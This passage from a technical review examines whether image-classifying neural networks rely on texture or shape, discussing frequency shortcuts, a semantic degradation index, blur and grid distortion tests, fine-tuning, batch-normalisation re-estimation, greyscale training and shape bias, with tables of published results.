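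For people, the curve was one octave wide and peaked at around 28 to 56 cycles per image. For networks, its width ranged from 2.3 octaves in a vision transformer to 6 octaves in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Six octaves is a 64-fold range of frequencies, which covers nearly all the frequencies a 224-pixel image can contain.

Noise in a frequency band can impair recognition even if a person or network could recognise the image without that band. Blur at sigma 2 leaves 29% of the amplitude at 28 cycles and less than 1% at 56, so it removes most of the band in which people are sensitive to noise. Yet people named 87% of the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues made from photographs blurred at sigma 2. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise and removing frequencies give different results in people. The same may be true of networks.

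They also found that networks with narrower bands tended to choose shape more often in the cue-conflict test. Band width accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks. But adversarial training widens the band, and Gavrikov and Keuper found that it also raises shape bias, so a network doesn't need a narrow band to prefer shape.

Another method points to finer detail. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, examined the kind of small, misleading changes used in adversarial training. In ordinary networks, these changes had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the highest, whereas the curves of Subramanian and colleagues centre on fairly low frequencies. The two methods measure sensitivity to different disturbances, and neither shows whether a network uses a given band for fur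 or for the edge of an ear.

### Recognising a class from 5% of the frequencies

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) removed frequencies instead of adding noise. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, they searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They divided the spectrum into blocks, tried random selections of 60% of the blocks, and kept the selections that gave the network its best results on that class. After six rounds with progressively smaller blocks, about 5% of the frequencies remained. They then filtered test photographs of the class to keep only those frequencies and counted how many the network still recognised.

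| Photographs of the class still recognised | Classes, ResNet-50 | Classes, ViT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 421 | 520 |
| More than 30% | 149 | 183 |
| More than 50% | 33 | 54 |
| More than 70% | 5 | 7 |
| More than 90% | 1 | 1 |

ResNet-50 recognised more than half the photographs in 33 of the 1,000 classes when given only 5% of the frequencies. The true number of classes may be higher, because Wang and colleagues limited their search to save time and may have missed some strong shortcuts. With 22% of the frequencies, the number rises to 782, but those images look almost like the originals.

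The class above 90% is the window screen. A smaller ResNet recognised 66% of ordinary photographs of window screens and 94% of the filtered ones. This could be a shortcut, or the network may label many heavily filtered images "window screen" whatever they show. That would also raise its score, because the test doesn't count other images wrongly given that label. The second explanation is plausible, since Sun and Lampert's network gave the label to random black and white pixels.

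Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the shortcuts correspond to textures. Networks did better on shortcut classes than on other classes when the test photographs had noise, blur or similar damage, but worse when the test images were cartoons, paintings and other renditions that lack the natural surface. This supports the texture reading for some classes. However, in tests on small photographs of aeroplanes, the surviving patterns were stripes that the researchers matched to lines in the picture, so a small set of frequencies can also carry contours. Such a set can consist of low frequencies, which blur would leave in place.

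### An index of lost category information

Even if blur removed only texture, its strength would be hard to compare with that of tile shuffling. A sigma of 2 and a 6 by 6 grid have no common unit, and the four image metrics do not provide one. Jiang and colleagues show this by shifting a photograph five pixels sideways, which sharply lowers edge similarity and gradient correlation but leaves the object as easy to recognise as before.

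Jiang and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Degradation Index, which estimates how much an operation blurs the differences between categories. It works on the same kind of 800-image, 16-category set as their other tests:

1. They shrink each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and use it whole, in quarters and in sixteenths, which makes 21 regions.
2. In each region, and for each colour channel, a wavelet transform separates coarse from fine patterns and records how strong each is at each position. Strung together, these values come to roughly 250,000 numbers per photograph.
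3. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of these numbers that vary most among the unaltered photographs. It reduces each photograph to at most 512 numbers.
4. Linear discriminant analysis finds up to 15 directions in which the 16 categories of unaltered photographs lie furthest apart, relative to the spread within each category.
5. Altered photographs go through the same steps with the same settings, so that they land in the same 15-dimensional space.

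In that space, zᵢ is the position of photograph i, μₖ the centre of category k, nₖ the number of photographs in the category and μ the centre of all the photographs. The scatter between and within categories is

S_B = Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖²

S_W = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖²

where the inner sum in S_W covers the photographs of category k. Their ratio, J = S_B / S_W, is high when the categories form tight, distant clusters. The index compares this ratio before and after the operation:

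SDI = 1 − J_cond / J_clean

If three cats are at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line and three dogs are at 7, 8 and 9, the category centres are 2 and 8 and the overall centre is 5. S_B is then 54, S_W is 4 and J is 13.5. If blur moves the cats to 2, 3 and 4 and the dogs to 6, 7 and 8, S_B falls to 24 and S_W stays at 4, so J falls to 6. The index is 1 − 6/13.5, or 0.56. An index of 0 means the categories are as separable as they were before blurring.

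### Bending shapes instead of shuffling tiles

To disrupt shape, Jiang and colleagues used grid distortion instead of patch shuffling. They object that shuffling mixes pieces of the object with pieces of the background and adds borders between tiles. Grid distortion lays a regular grid over the image, moves the grid lines or points by random amounts, and smoothly shifts the pixels in between, so no borders appear.

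With 8 grid steps and a displacement limit of 0.8, distortion lowers edge similarity to 0.22 and gradient correlation to 0.02, while local variance and high-frequency energy stay at about 0.81 and 0.82. By the first two metrics, it disrupts shape even more than the 6-by-6 shuffle, but the five-pixel shift shows that these scores can drop merely because edges have moved. Distortion usually bends a cat's ear but leaves its pointed contour connected, while a fine grid of tiles often cuts it into pieces.

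### The matched comparison

Jiang and colleagues tested five convolutional networks on many strengths of blur and distortion, and plotted retained accuracy against the index. At similar index values, blur reduced accuracy more than distortion did in all five networks. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least as these two operations define them. Burgert and colleagues had ranked shape above texture.

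The five transformers they tested retained more accuracy than the convolutional networks over most of the blur range. Under distortion, the two groups did about equally well at low index values, but most transformers did better at high ones.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar result with brain scans. They used recordings from eight people who had looked at photographs in a scanner, and fitted linear models that predict visual cortex activity from a network's internal responses. When they gave the networks blurred or distorted copies of the photographs, the predictions became worse, but less so for transformers. This test measures how stable the networks' responses are and doesn't show whether they use texture or shape.

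### How much does the matching explain?

Jiang and colleagues' own unmatched figures contradict the suggestion that matching reversed the ranking. That suggestion comes from the contrast they draw between their conclusion and the one from unmatched operations. The table compares distortion at the setting above with Gaussian blur at sigma 2, before matching.

| Network | Accuracy retained under distortion | Difference from blur (points) |
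|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.3% | +8.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 74.5% | +10.1 |
| InceptionV3 | 70.0% | +3.5 |
| MobileNetV4 | 72.1% | +1.1 |
| EfficientNet | 72.7% | −2.8 |
| Swin (transformer) | 84.2% | +4.7 |
| ViT (transformer) | 78.4% | +5.3 |
| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 85.9% | +0.7 |
| BEiTv2 (transformer) | 87.2% | +0.5 |
| DeiT3 (transformer) | 85.3% | −8.2 |

Before matching, four of the five convolutional networks lost more to blur than to distortion, though MobileNetV4's one-point gap could be chance. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet, and may have made it clearer for MobileNetV4.

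Most of the reversal seems to come from the new shape operation. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 with basic training retained 28% of its accuracy on finely shuffled tiles, while Jiang and colleagues' ResNet-50 retained 72% under distortion. Differences between the networks and photographs are unlikely to explain the 44-point gap. The texture operation also changed, from a bilateral filter to the harsher Gaussian blur, but Burgert and colleagues had found similar patterns with both.

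Researchers would have to compare blur with shuffled tiles at equal index values to isolate the effect of matching, but Jiang and colleagues matched blur only with distortion. Their result and Burgert and colleagues' result could therefore both be right. For example, a network that recognises cats by their ears might still recognise a cat when distortion bends the ears, but fail when shuffling splits them into pieces.

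### Is the index a fair scale?

The matched comparison also depends on whether equal index values mean equal damage. There are at least three reasons for doubt.

The index starts from images 128 pixels wide, while the networks received images 224 pixels wide. Blur removes detail between 64 and 112 cycles per image, which only the larger images can hold. The index leaves out most of this loss because shrinking the photographs to 128 pixels removes that detail even from the unaltered versions.

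The wavelet values also depend on position. If distortion moves an ear by 15 pixels, the values that described the ear move to other places in the list, and the index can rise even though the ear is still recognisable. This is a milder form of the problem that Jiang and colleagues found in the older shape metrics. Computing the index for their five-pixel shift would show how serious the problem is.

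The two effects make blur look milder and distortion look harsher than they are for a network. Pairs with equal index values would then combine a severe blur with a mild distortion, so networks could do worse on the blurred images whichever cue they relied on. The size of this bias is unclear, but it favours Jiang and colleagues' conclusion.

The third problem is that Jiang and colleagues fitted the space and computed J_clean on the same 800 photographs. With up to 512 numbers per photograph, discriminant analysis can find directions that separate these particular photographs by chance. If the 16 labels were assigned at random and the analysis used all 512 components without any correction, about 64% (512/799) of the scatter in the fitted space would still lie between the "categories", compared with about 2% on new photographs. Part of J_clean therefore probably reflects details peculiar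 to the 800 photographs, and disturbing those details raises the index without removing anything that identifies the category. Fitting the space on some of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would avoid this.

Jiang and colleagues checked the index against three other measures of separation and describe the trends as "broadly consistent" with it. Mahalanobis distance measures how far apart points or groups are relative to their spread. Centroid margin usually means how much closer a photograph is to its own category's centre than to the nearest other one, and Bhattacharyya distance measures how little two distributions overlap. The agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on the exact formula for J. But if the three measures use the same wavelet features, they share the index's problems with resolution and position.

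Jiang and colleagues say that the index reduces the problem of unequal damage but does not make the operations identical, and that their conclusions depend on the chosen features, images and networks. The index also does not account for a network's training images. DeiT3, whose published training recipe includes blurred images, is the only transformer that lost less to blur than to distortion.

### People as the yardstick

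Human accuracy is another possible scale, and it requires no handcrafted features. Kim and colleagues used it to check whether the shape and texture images in their new test were about equally hard. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, a gap of 12 points. The gap for the older cue-conflict images was 36 points.

The same idea applies to Burgert and colleagues' data. The coarse 3-by-3 shuffle and the bilateral filter were almost equally mild for people, who retained 96.5% and 97.9% of their accuracy. Of the eight convolutional networks, counting both ResNet-50s, all but EfficientNet-B5 lost more accuracy to the filter than to the shuffle. The differences ranged from about 2 points for ConvNeXtV2 to 10 for ConvMixer.

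This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' ranking, but human accuracy close to 100% is a poor measure of how much information an operation removes, because two operations can remove very different amounts before people start making mistakes. People may also ignore details that networks use, so an operation that is harmless to people could remove a lot of information useful to a network. The coarse grid also mostly tests the arrangement of parts, not local shape.

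Burgert and colleagues' main claim rests on the fine grid, where people retained only 76%. None of their filtered images were that hard for people. A matched test would need a blur strong enough to bring people down to 76%, which would probably remove many eyes and ears along with the fur.

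## Is the lost accuracy due to missing information or to unfamiliar images?

Blur may lower accuracy partly because soft edges are unfamiliar to the classifiers, and not only because it removes information. The more of the loss this unfamiliarity explains, the less the loss supports either the view that the classifiers rely on texture or the view that they rely on local shape.

Researchers can estimate how much of the lost accuracy is due to unfamiliar images by training a network on altered images and testing it again. If accuracy returns, the altered images still contained enough information to identify the class.

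### What a recovery proves

Training on blurred photographs could restore accuracy whether the texture reading or the local-shape reading is right, so the recovery doesn't distinguish between them. If a network recognises cats by their fur (the texture reading), blur removes that cue, and retraining can restore accuracy by teaching the network to use the ears instead. If the network used the ears all along, but with filters tuned to sharp edges (the local-shape reading), blur also lowers its accuracy, and retraining can also restore it.

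In both cases, the recovery shows that the remaining cues are enough to recognise a cat, but not that the original network used them. The same limitation applies to Hooker and colleagues' method of deleting pixels and retraining.

A test that keeps the network's weights fixed is more informative, because the network can't learn a new cue. The table shows what to expect in three idealised cases.

| Why accuracy fell | After retraining | After an adjustment with fixed weights |
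|---|---|---|
| The image no longer shows the class | No recovery | No recovery |
| The network's cue has gone, but others remain | Recovery | Little recovery |
| The network's cue remains but looks unfamiliar | Recovery | Possible recovery |

Real losses are probably a mixture of all three. A simple way to compare experiments is the share of the loss that a network regains:

share regained = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy on originals − accuracy before)

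If blur lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% and retraining on blurred images raises it to 84%, the network has regained 80% of the loss (24 of 30 points). Missing information can then explain at most about 6 points, since better training might recover some of those too.

### Fine-tuning on blurred photographs

Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 by training the already trained network for three more passes through ImageNet's training photographs, with different mixtures of sharp and blurred images. The table gives top-5 accuracy in per cent. Each column after the first two shows results for a separately fine-tuned network.

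| Test images | Original network | Sharp and radius 4 | Sharp and radii 2 to 8 | Radius 8 only | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Disk blur, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Disk blur, radius 8 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 73.2 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 83.3 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

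The original network lost 30 points of top-5 accuracy on images blurred with a disk of radius 8. Fine-tuning on a range of disk blurs recovered 87% of that loss and lowered accuracy on sharp photographs by only 0.3 points. Missing information therefore explains at most about 4 of the 30 points. It might explain a larger share of the loss in top-1 accuracy, because a network that can no longer distinguish two terrier breeds may still include both in its top five answers.

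The network fine-tuned only on photographs blurred at radius 8 gives the clearest evidence that unfamiliar images lower accuracy. It classified 88.4% of the blurred photographs correctly but only 16.1% of the sharp ones. A sharp photograph contains all the information in its blurred copy, so missing information can't explain any of this 72-point gap.

Despite the recovery, the fine-tuned networks may still use texture, because a network could learn to recognise faint patterns that survive the blur. Disk blur with a radius of 8 pixels preserves up to 13% of the contrast of fine patterns with stripes about 10 pixels apart, although it swaps their light and dark parts. A Gaussian blur that halves contrast at the same frequency would leave about 2%.

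Fine-tuning helped much less with semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel with the object it belongs to. The usual score divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area. It fell from 70.0% on sharp photographs to 23.1% at radius 8, and fine-tuning raised it to 43.0%, recovering 42% of the loss. This makes sense if blur leaves enough information to name an object but not enough to locate its edges exactly.

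Vasiljevic and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned network's internal responses to a sharp photograph and its blurred copy. The responses still differed in the early layers but were similar at the last pooling layer and, to a lesser extent, at the one before. The network apparently learned to respond similarly to the two versions only in its late layers, without first undoing the blur. The comparison used only one photograph, and it doesn't show which features the late layers used.

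Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found a large recovery in accuracy under much heavier blur, relative to image size. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and repeated each experiment ten times. After training on sharp photographs alone, the network correctly classified about 20% of photographs blurred at sigma 2, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers blurred 10% to 20% of the training photographs, accuracy on blurred photographs rose above 80%. The same network design reaches about 93% on sharp photographs.

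A pattern with 6 cycles per image keeps only 6% of its amplitude under this blur, so the network must have recognised most objects with very little fine detail. It may have used broad areas of colour, which blur also preserves, instead of shape. For example, a large patch of blue could help to identify a ship or a plane.

### Training without colour

The greyscale equivalent of this test is to train a network only on greyscale images. *Pre-training on Grayscale ImageNet Improves Medical Image Classification* (Xie and Richmond, 2018) trained one Inception-V3 on ImageNet in colour and another on ImageNet in greyscale, then tested each on the kind of images it was trained on.

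| Training and test images | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 73.72% | 91.69% |
| Greyscale | 73.23% | 91.17% |

The difference in top-1 accuracy is half a point. The ordinary ResNet-34 in *The Shape of Events* was trained on colour photographs and lost 11.5 points when tested without colour. The designs differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the ResNet's loss came from not having been trained on greyscale images. Other cues in ImageNet photographs can almost fully replace colour.

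The half-point gap is uncertain, because it amounts to about 245 of 50,000 photographs and retraining the same network can produce small differences. Xie and Richmond trained each network until it stopped improving, which took about 84 passes through the training photographs for the colour network and 100 for the greyscale one. The colour network was less accurate than the best published Inception-V3, which reached 78.0%, so a better-trained network might have made more use of colour.

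Some classes still depended on colour. The greyscale network did worse on mink and ice cream, and mistook some ice cream for chocolate sauce. It did better on printers and piers, while the colour network often mistook piers for suspension bridges. Gains and losses like these partly cancel out in the average accuracy.

Ordinary networks may still use colour when it is available, as GoogLeNet apparently did for lifeboats and tennis balls.

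### People and specially trained networks

Testing people is another way to check how much information remains. If they can recognise a blurred object, the image must still contain enough information to identify it. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 on 12 kinds of image distortion. Each experiment had five or six participants, except the one on colour, which had three. They used the same procedure and 16 categories as the 2017 colour experiment, and collected 82,880 human answers.

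People and networks performed similarly on greyscale images, but people did much better than networks on images blurred with Gaussian filters of increasing width. The blurred images therefore contained useful information that the networks failed to use.

People's advantage under blur could also come from familiarity, because they see blurred objects whenever something is out of focus. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that people had never seen many of the other distortions and still coped with them better than the networks did.

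The networks also favoured certain categories as the images got worse, while people's answers stayed spread across all 16. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle. Under a distortion that scrambles the positions of an image's stripe patterns, it favoured dogs and birds. The preferred category changed with the distortion, so the network may have treated the distortion itself as evidence for a class.

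Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s from scratch on distorted images from the 16 categories, using one distortion for each network. Every network, including the one trained on blurred images, beat people by a wide margin on its own distortion. An ordinary convolutional design can therefore use the information that remains after blur.

However, training on one distortion rarely helped with another and sometimes made performance worse. For example, two kinds of noise look similar to people, but networks trained on either kind were close to chance on the other. One kind adds a random amount to every pixel, and the other turns random pixels black or white. Even networks trained on eight kinds of images, which included every condition except one type of noise, got 11% to 14% right on the missing type. Chance was 6.25%, and networks trained on the missing noise scored above 70%.

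This makes it less likely that training on blur teaches networks to use shape in a general, human-like way. A network that relied on the overall form of objects should also cope better with other changes that preserve that form. The argument is weaker for noise, which can hide contours as well as texture. Training on one type of blur also doesn't always help with another. Fine-tuning VGG-16 on disk blur raised its accuracy under camera shake from 69.0% to 80.8%, but lowered it under horizontal motion blur from 83.3% to 80.7%. Horizontal blur leaves detail in the vertical direction sharp, so the images look different from disk-blurred ones. The network had apparently learned something specific to the blurs it was trained on.

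Greyscale training may transfer better to distorted images. According to *On the impact of greyscale imagenet pre-training for chest x-ray model transferability*, ResNet-50s trained on greyscale ImageNet were on average 4.2% to 4.4% more accurate than a colour-trained one across a range of distortions. But the tests came from a toolkit that reuses the distortions from Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, and some of those images, such as the noisy ones, are grey as well as distorted. Part of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with grey images.

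### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

The closest available test with fixed weights uses batch normalisation, a step that many convolutional networks apply after each layer of filters. It puts the filters' responses on a common scale:

normalised response = (response − μ) / σ

Here μ is a filter's average response and σ is the standard deviation of its responses, not the width of a blur. A trained network normally uses the μ and σ from its training photographs. Blur weakens the responses of filters for fine edges, so the stored values no longer match those responses.

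For example, suppose an edge filter's responses average 10 on sharp photographs, with a standard deviation of 4, and 3 on blurred photographs, with a standard deviation of 1. A clear edge in a blurred photograph gives a response of 5. With the stored values, this becomes (5 − 10)/4 = −1.25, which the next layer treats as an unusually weak response. With values from blurred photographs, it becomes (5 − 3)/1 = 2, the same result that a response of 18 on a sharp photograph gives with the stored values.

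Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, re-estimated μ and σ² on distorted images from ImageNet-C. This requires no labels and leaves the filters unchanged. When few distorted images are available, they mix the new average with the stored one:

μ = (N · μ_training + n · μ_distorted) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of distorted images, and N sets how much weight the training value gets. The same weighting applies to σ². With N = 16 and a single distorted image, the value computed from that image has a weight of only 1/17, but even this reduced ResNet-50's errors slightly. With no weight on the training values, the network needed about 8 images to beat its original performance, and the gains levelled off after about 16 to 32.

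Averaged over the distortions in ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6% when the adjustment used 8 images at a time, and to 50.7% when it used all 50,000. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar rise, from 39.2% to 48.7%. Assuming ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of undamaged photographs correctly, the adjustment with all 50,000 images regained about 31% of the average loss.

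These averages cover noise, weather and other damage as well as blur. Mummadi and colleagues found a 34-point gain for Gaussian blur alone, but their network had to choose among only 20 classes, so the gain may not carry over to all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The filters stay the same, so the recovered accuracy must come from features the original network had already learned. This makes it better evidence of unfamiliarity than accuracy recovered by retraining. It still doesn't show which cue the network uses, because re-estimation can amplify weak responses to texture as well as to contours. For example, the tabby's stripes survive moderate blur, and stronger responses to them could restore the answer "cat".

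Schneider and colleagues also measured how far each distortion shifted the normalisation statistics. Larger shifts came with more errors, and the relationship was especially close within groups of similar distortions, such as the blurs. This doesn't prove the shift caused the errors, because heavier blur both changes the statistics more and removes more information.

The adjustment improved all the families of ordinary ImageNet networks tested, but not networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. One of these had almost the same accuracy as before, and a larger one was slightly less accurate. Such varied training images may already include many distortions, in which case unfamiliarity would explain less of the accuracy these networks still lose.

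### Sharpening the image instead

Vasiljevic and colleagues also tried restoring the images instead of changing the network's weights. They blurred 10,000 validation photographs with the radius 8 disk, then sharpened them with a deblurring program that was given the exact shape of the blur. VGG-16's top-5 accuracy was 90.6% on the original photographs, 61.6% on the blurred ones and 87.0% on the sharpened ones. Sharpening therefore recovered 88% of the lost accuracy, almost the same share as fine-tuning.

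Deblurring can't recover information that is no longer in an image, but the program can fill gaps with plausible detail because it uses a statistical model of small patches of natural photographs. Much of the improvement probably still comes from information that survived in the blurred images in a form VGG-16 couldn't use. But deblurring restores faint texture along with edges, so this result fits a network that relies on either cue.

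### Training that changes the preferred cue

Training on altered images may also change which cue a network prefers. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with a random half of the images altered, then tested the networks on Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images. The shape and texture columns show the percentage of all test images that the networks classified by shape and by texture.

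| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Half rotated | 10.8 | 45.1 | 19.4% | 75.7% |
| Half with Gaussian blur | 14.1 | 41.7 | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| Half with distorted colours | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Half with added noise | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7% | 75.6% |

Training with blur raised shape bias by only about 6 points, and the network still gave three times as many texture answers as shape answers. Fine-tuning on blurred photographs recovered 87% of the accuracy that VGG-16 lost at radius 8. The networks and blurs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a network can learn to classify blurred images well while still relying more on texture than on shape.

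The effect of distorted colours may come from less reliance on colour rather than better use of shape. Cue-conflict images take their colours from the texture photograph, so a network that relies less on colour should give the texture answer less often. This can't explain the whole effect, because the network also gave more shape answers, and its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet classes rose from 22.4% to 28.1%.

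Cropping also affected shape bias. Standard training uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of a photograph, which often cuts off part of an object's outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Combining larger crops with stronger colour distortion, blur and noise, and training for longer, raised shape bias to 62.2%, with an ImageNet accuracy of 71.1%.

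Shape doesn't seem especially hard for convolutional networks to learn. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The researchers could also extract more shape information from the later layers of ImageNet-trained networks than the networks' answers reflected. These unused shape features might help explain why brief fine-tuning works so well on blurred images, though nobody has shown that fine-tuning uses them.

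Greyscale training images don't reliably increase shape preference either. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise different versions of the same photograph, two thirds of them in greyscale. It had a shape bias of 14.4%, compared with 21.9% for one trained in the usual way. The training task differed too, so greyscale may not have caused the decrease.

### Coping without colour, coping with blur and preferring shape

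*The Shape of Events* gives a more direct comparison, because all of its main networks have the same ResNet-34 design. Some were trained to match the class probabilities of another network, called a "teacher", as well as to predict the correct labels. One teacher was trained only on greyscale photographs, and another on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. An event camera records changes in brightness, so its images emphasise edges and contain no colour.

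The table gives accuracy in per cent on three versions of ImageNet's validation photographs.

| Training | Shape bias | Colour | Greyscale | Accuracy retained in greyscale | Edge drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 73.9 | 62.5 | 85% | 10.8 |
| Ordinary teacher | 21.4% | 74.7 | 63.0 | 84% | 11.6 |
| Greyscale teacher | 25.1% | 74.6 | 69.5 | 93% | 7.9 |
| Event-camera teacher | 37.5% | 69.7 | 64.6 | 93% | 13.3 |
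| Ordinary and stylised photographs | 42.8% | 72.2 | 62.5 | 87% | 25.8 |
| Adversarial training | 57.2% | 66.0 | 49.5 | 75% | 4.4 |

Learning from the greyscale teacher cut the accuracy lost without colour from 11.5 points to 5.1, but raised shape bias by only 4 points. The student also did worse than the ordinary network on edge drawings. It had learned to manage without colour, probably helped by seeing greyscale images during part of its training, but it hadn't become generally better at using contours.

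Adversarial training produced the strongest shape bias, but also the largest loss of accuracy on greyscale images and the lowest accuracy on edge drawings. A network can therefore classify by shape more often when cues conflict and still be worse at recognising objects from their contours alone.

Shape preference did little to help against blur either. The student trained with the event-camera teacher had a shape bias of 37.5%, but it had only a limited advantage over the ordinary network on ImageNet-C's blurred images and could do worse at high severities. The paper attributes this to the student's strong reliance on edges, which blur smooths along with texture.
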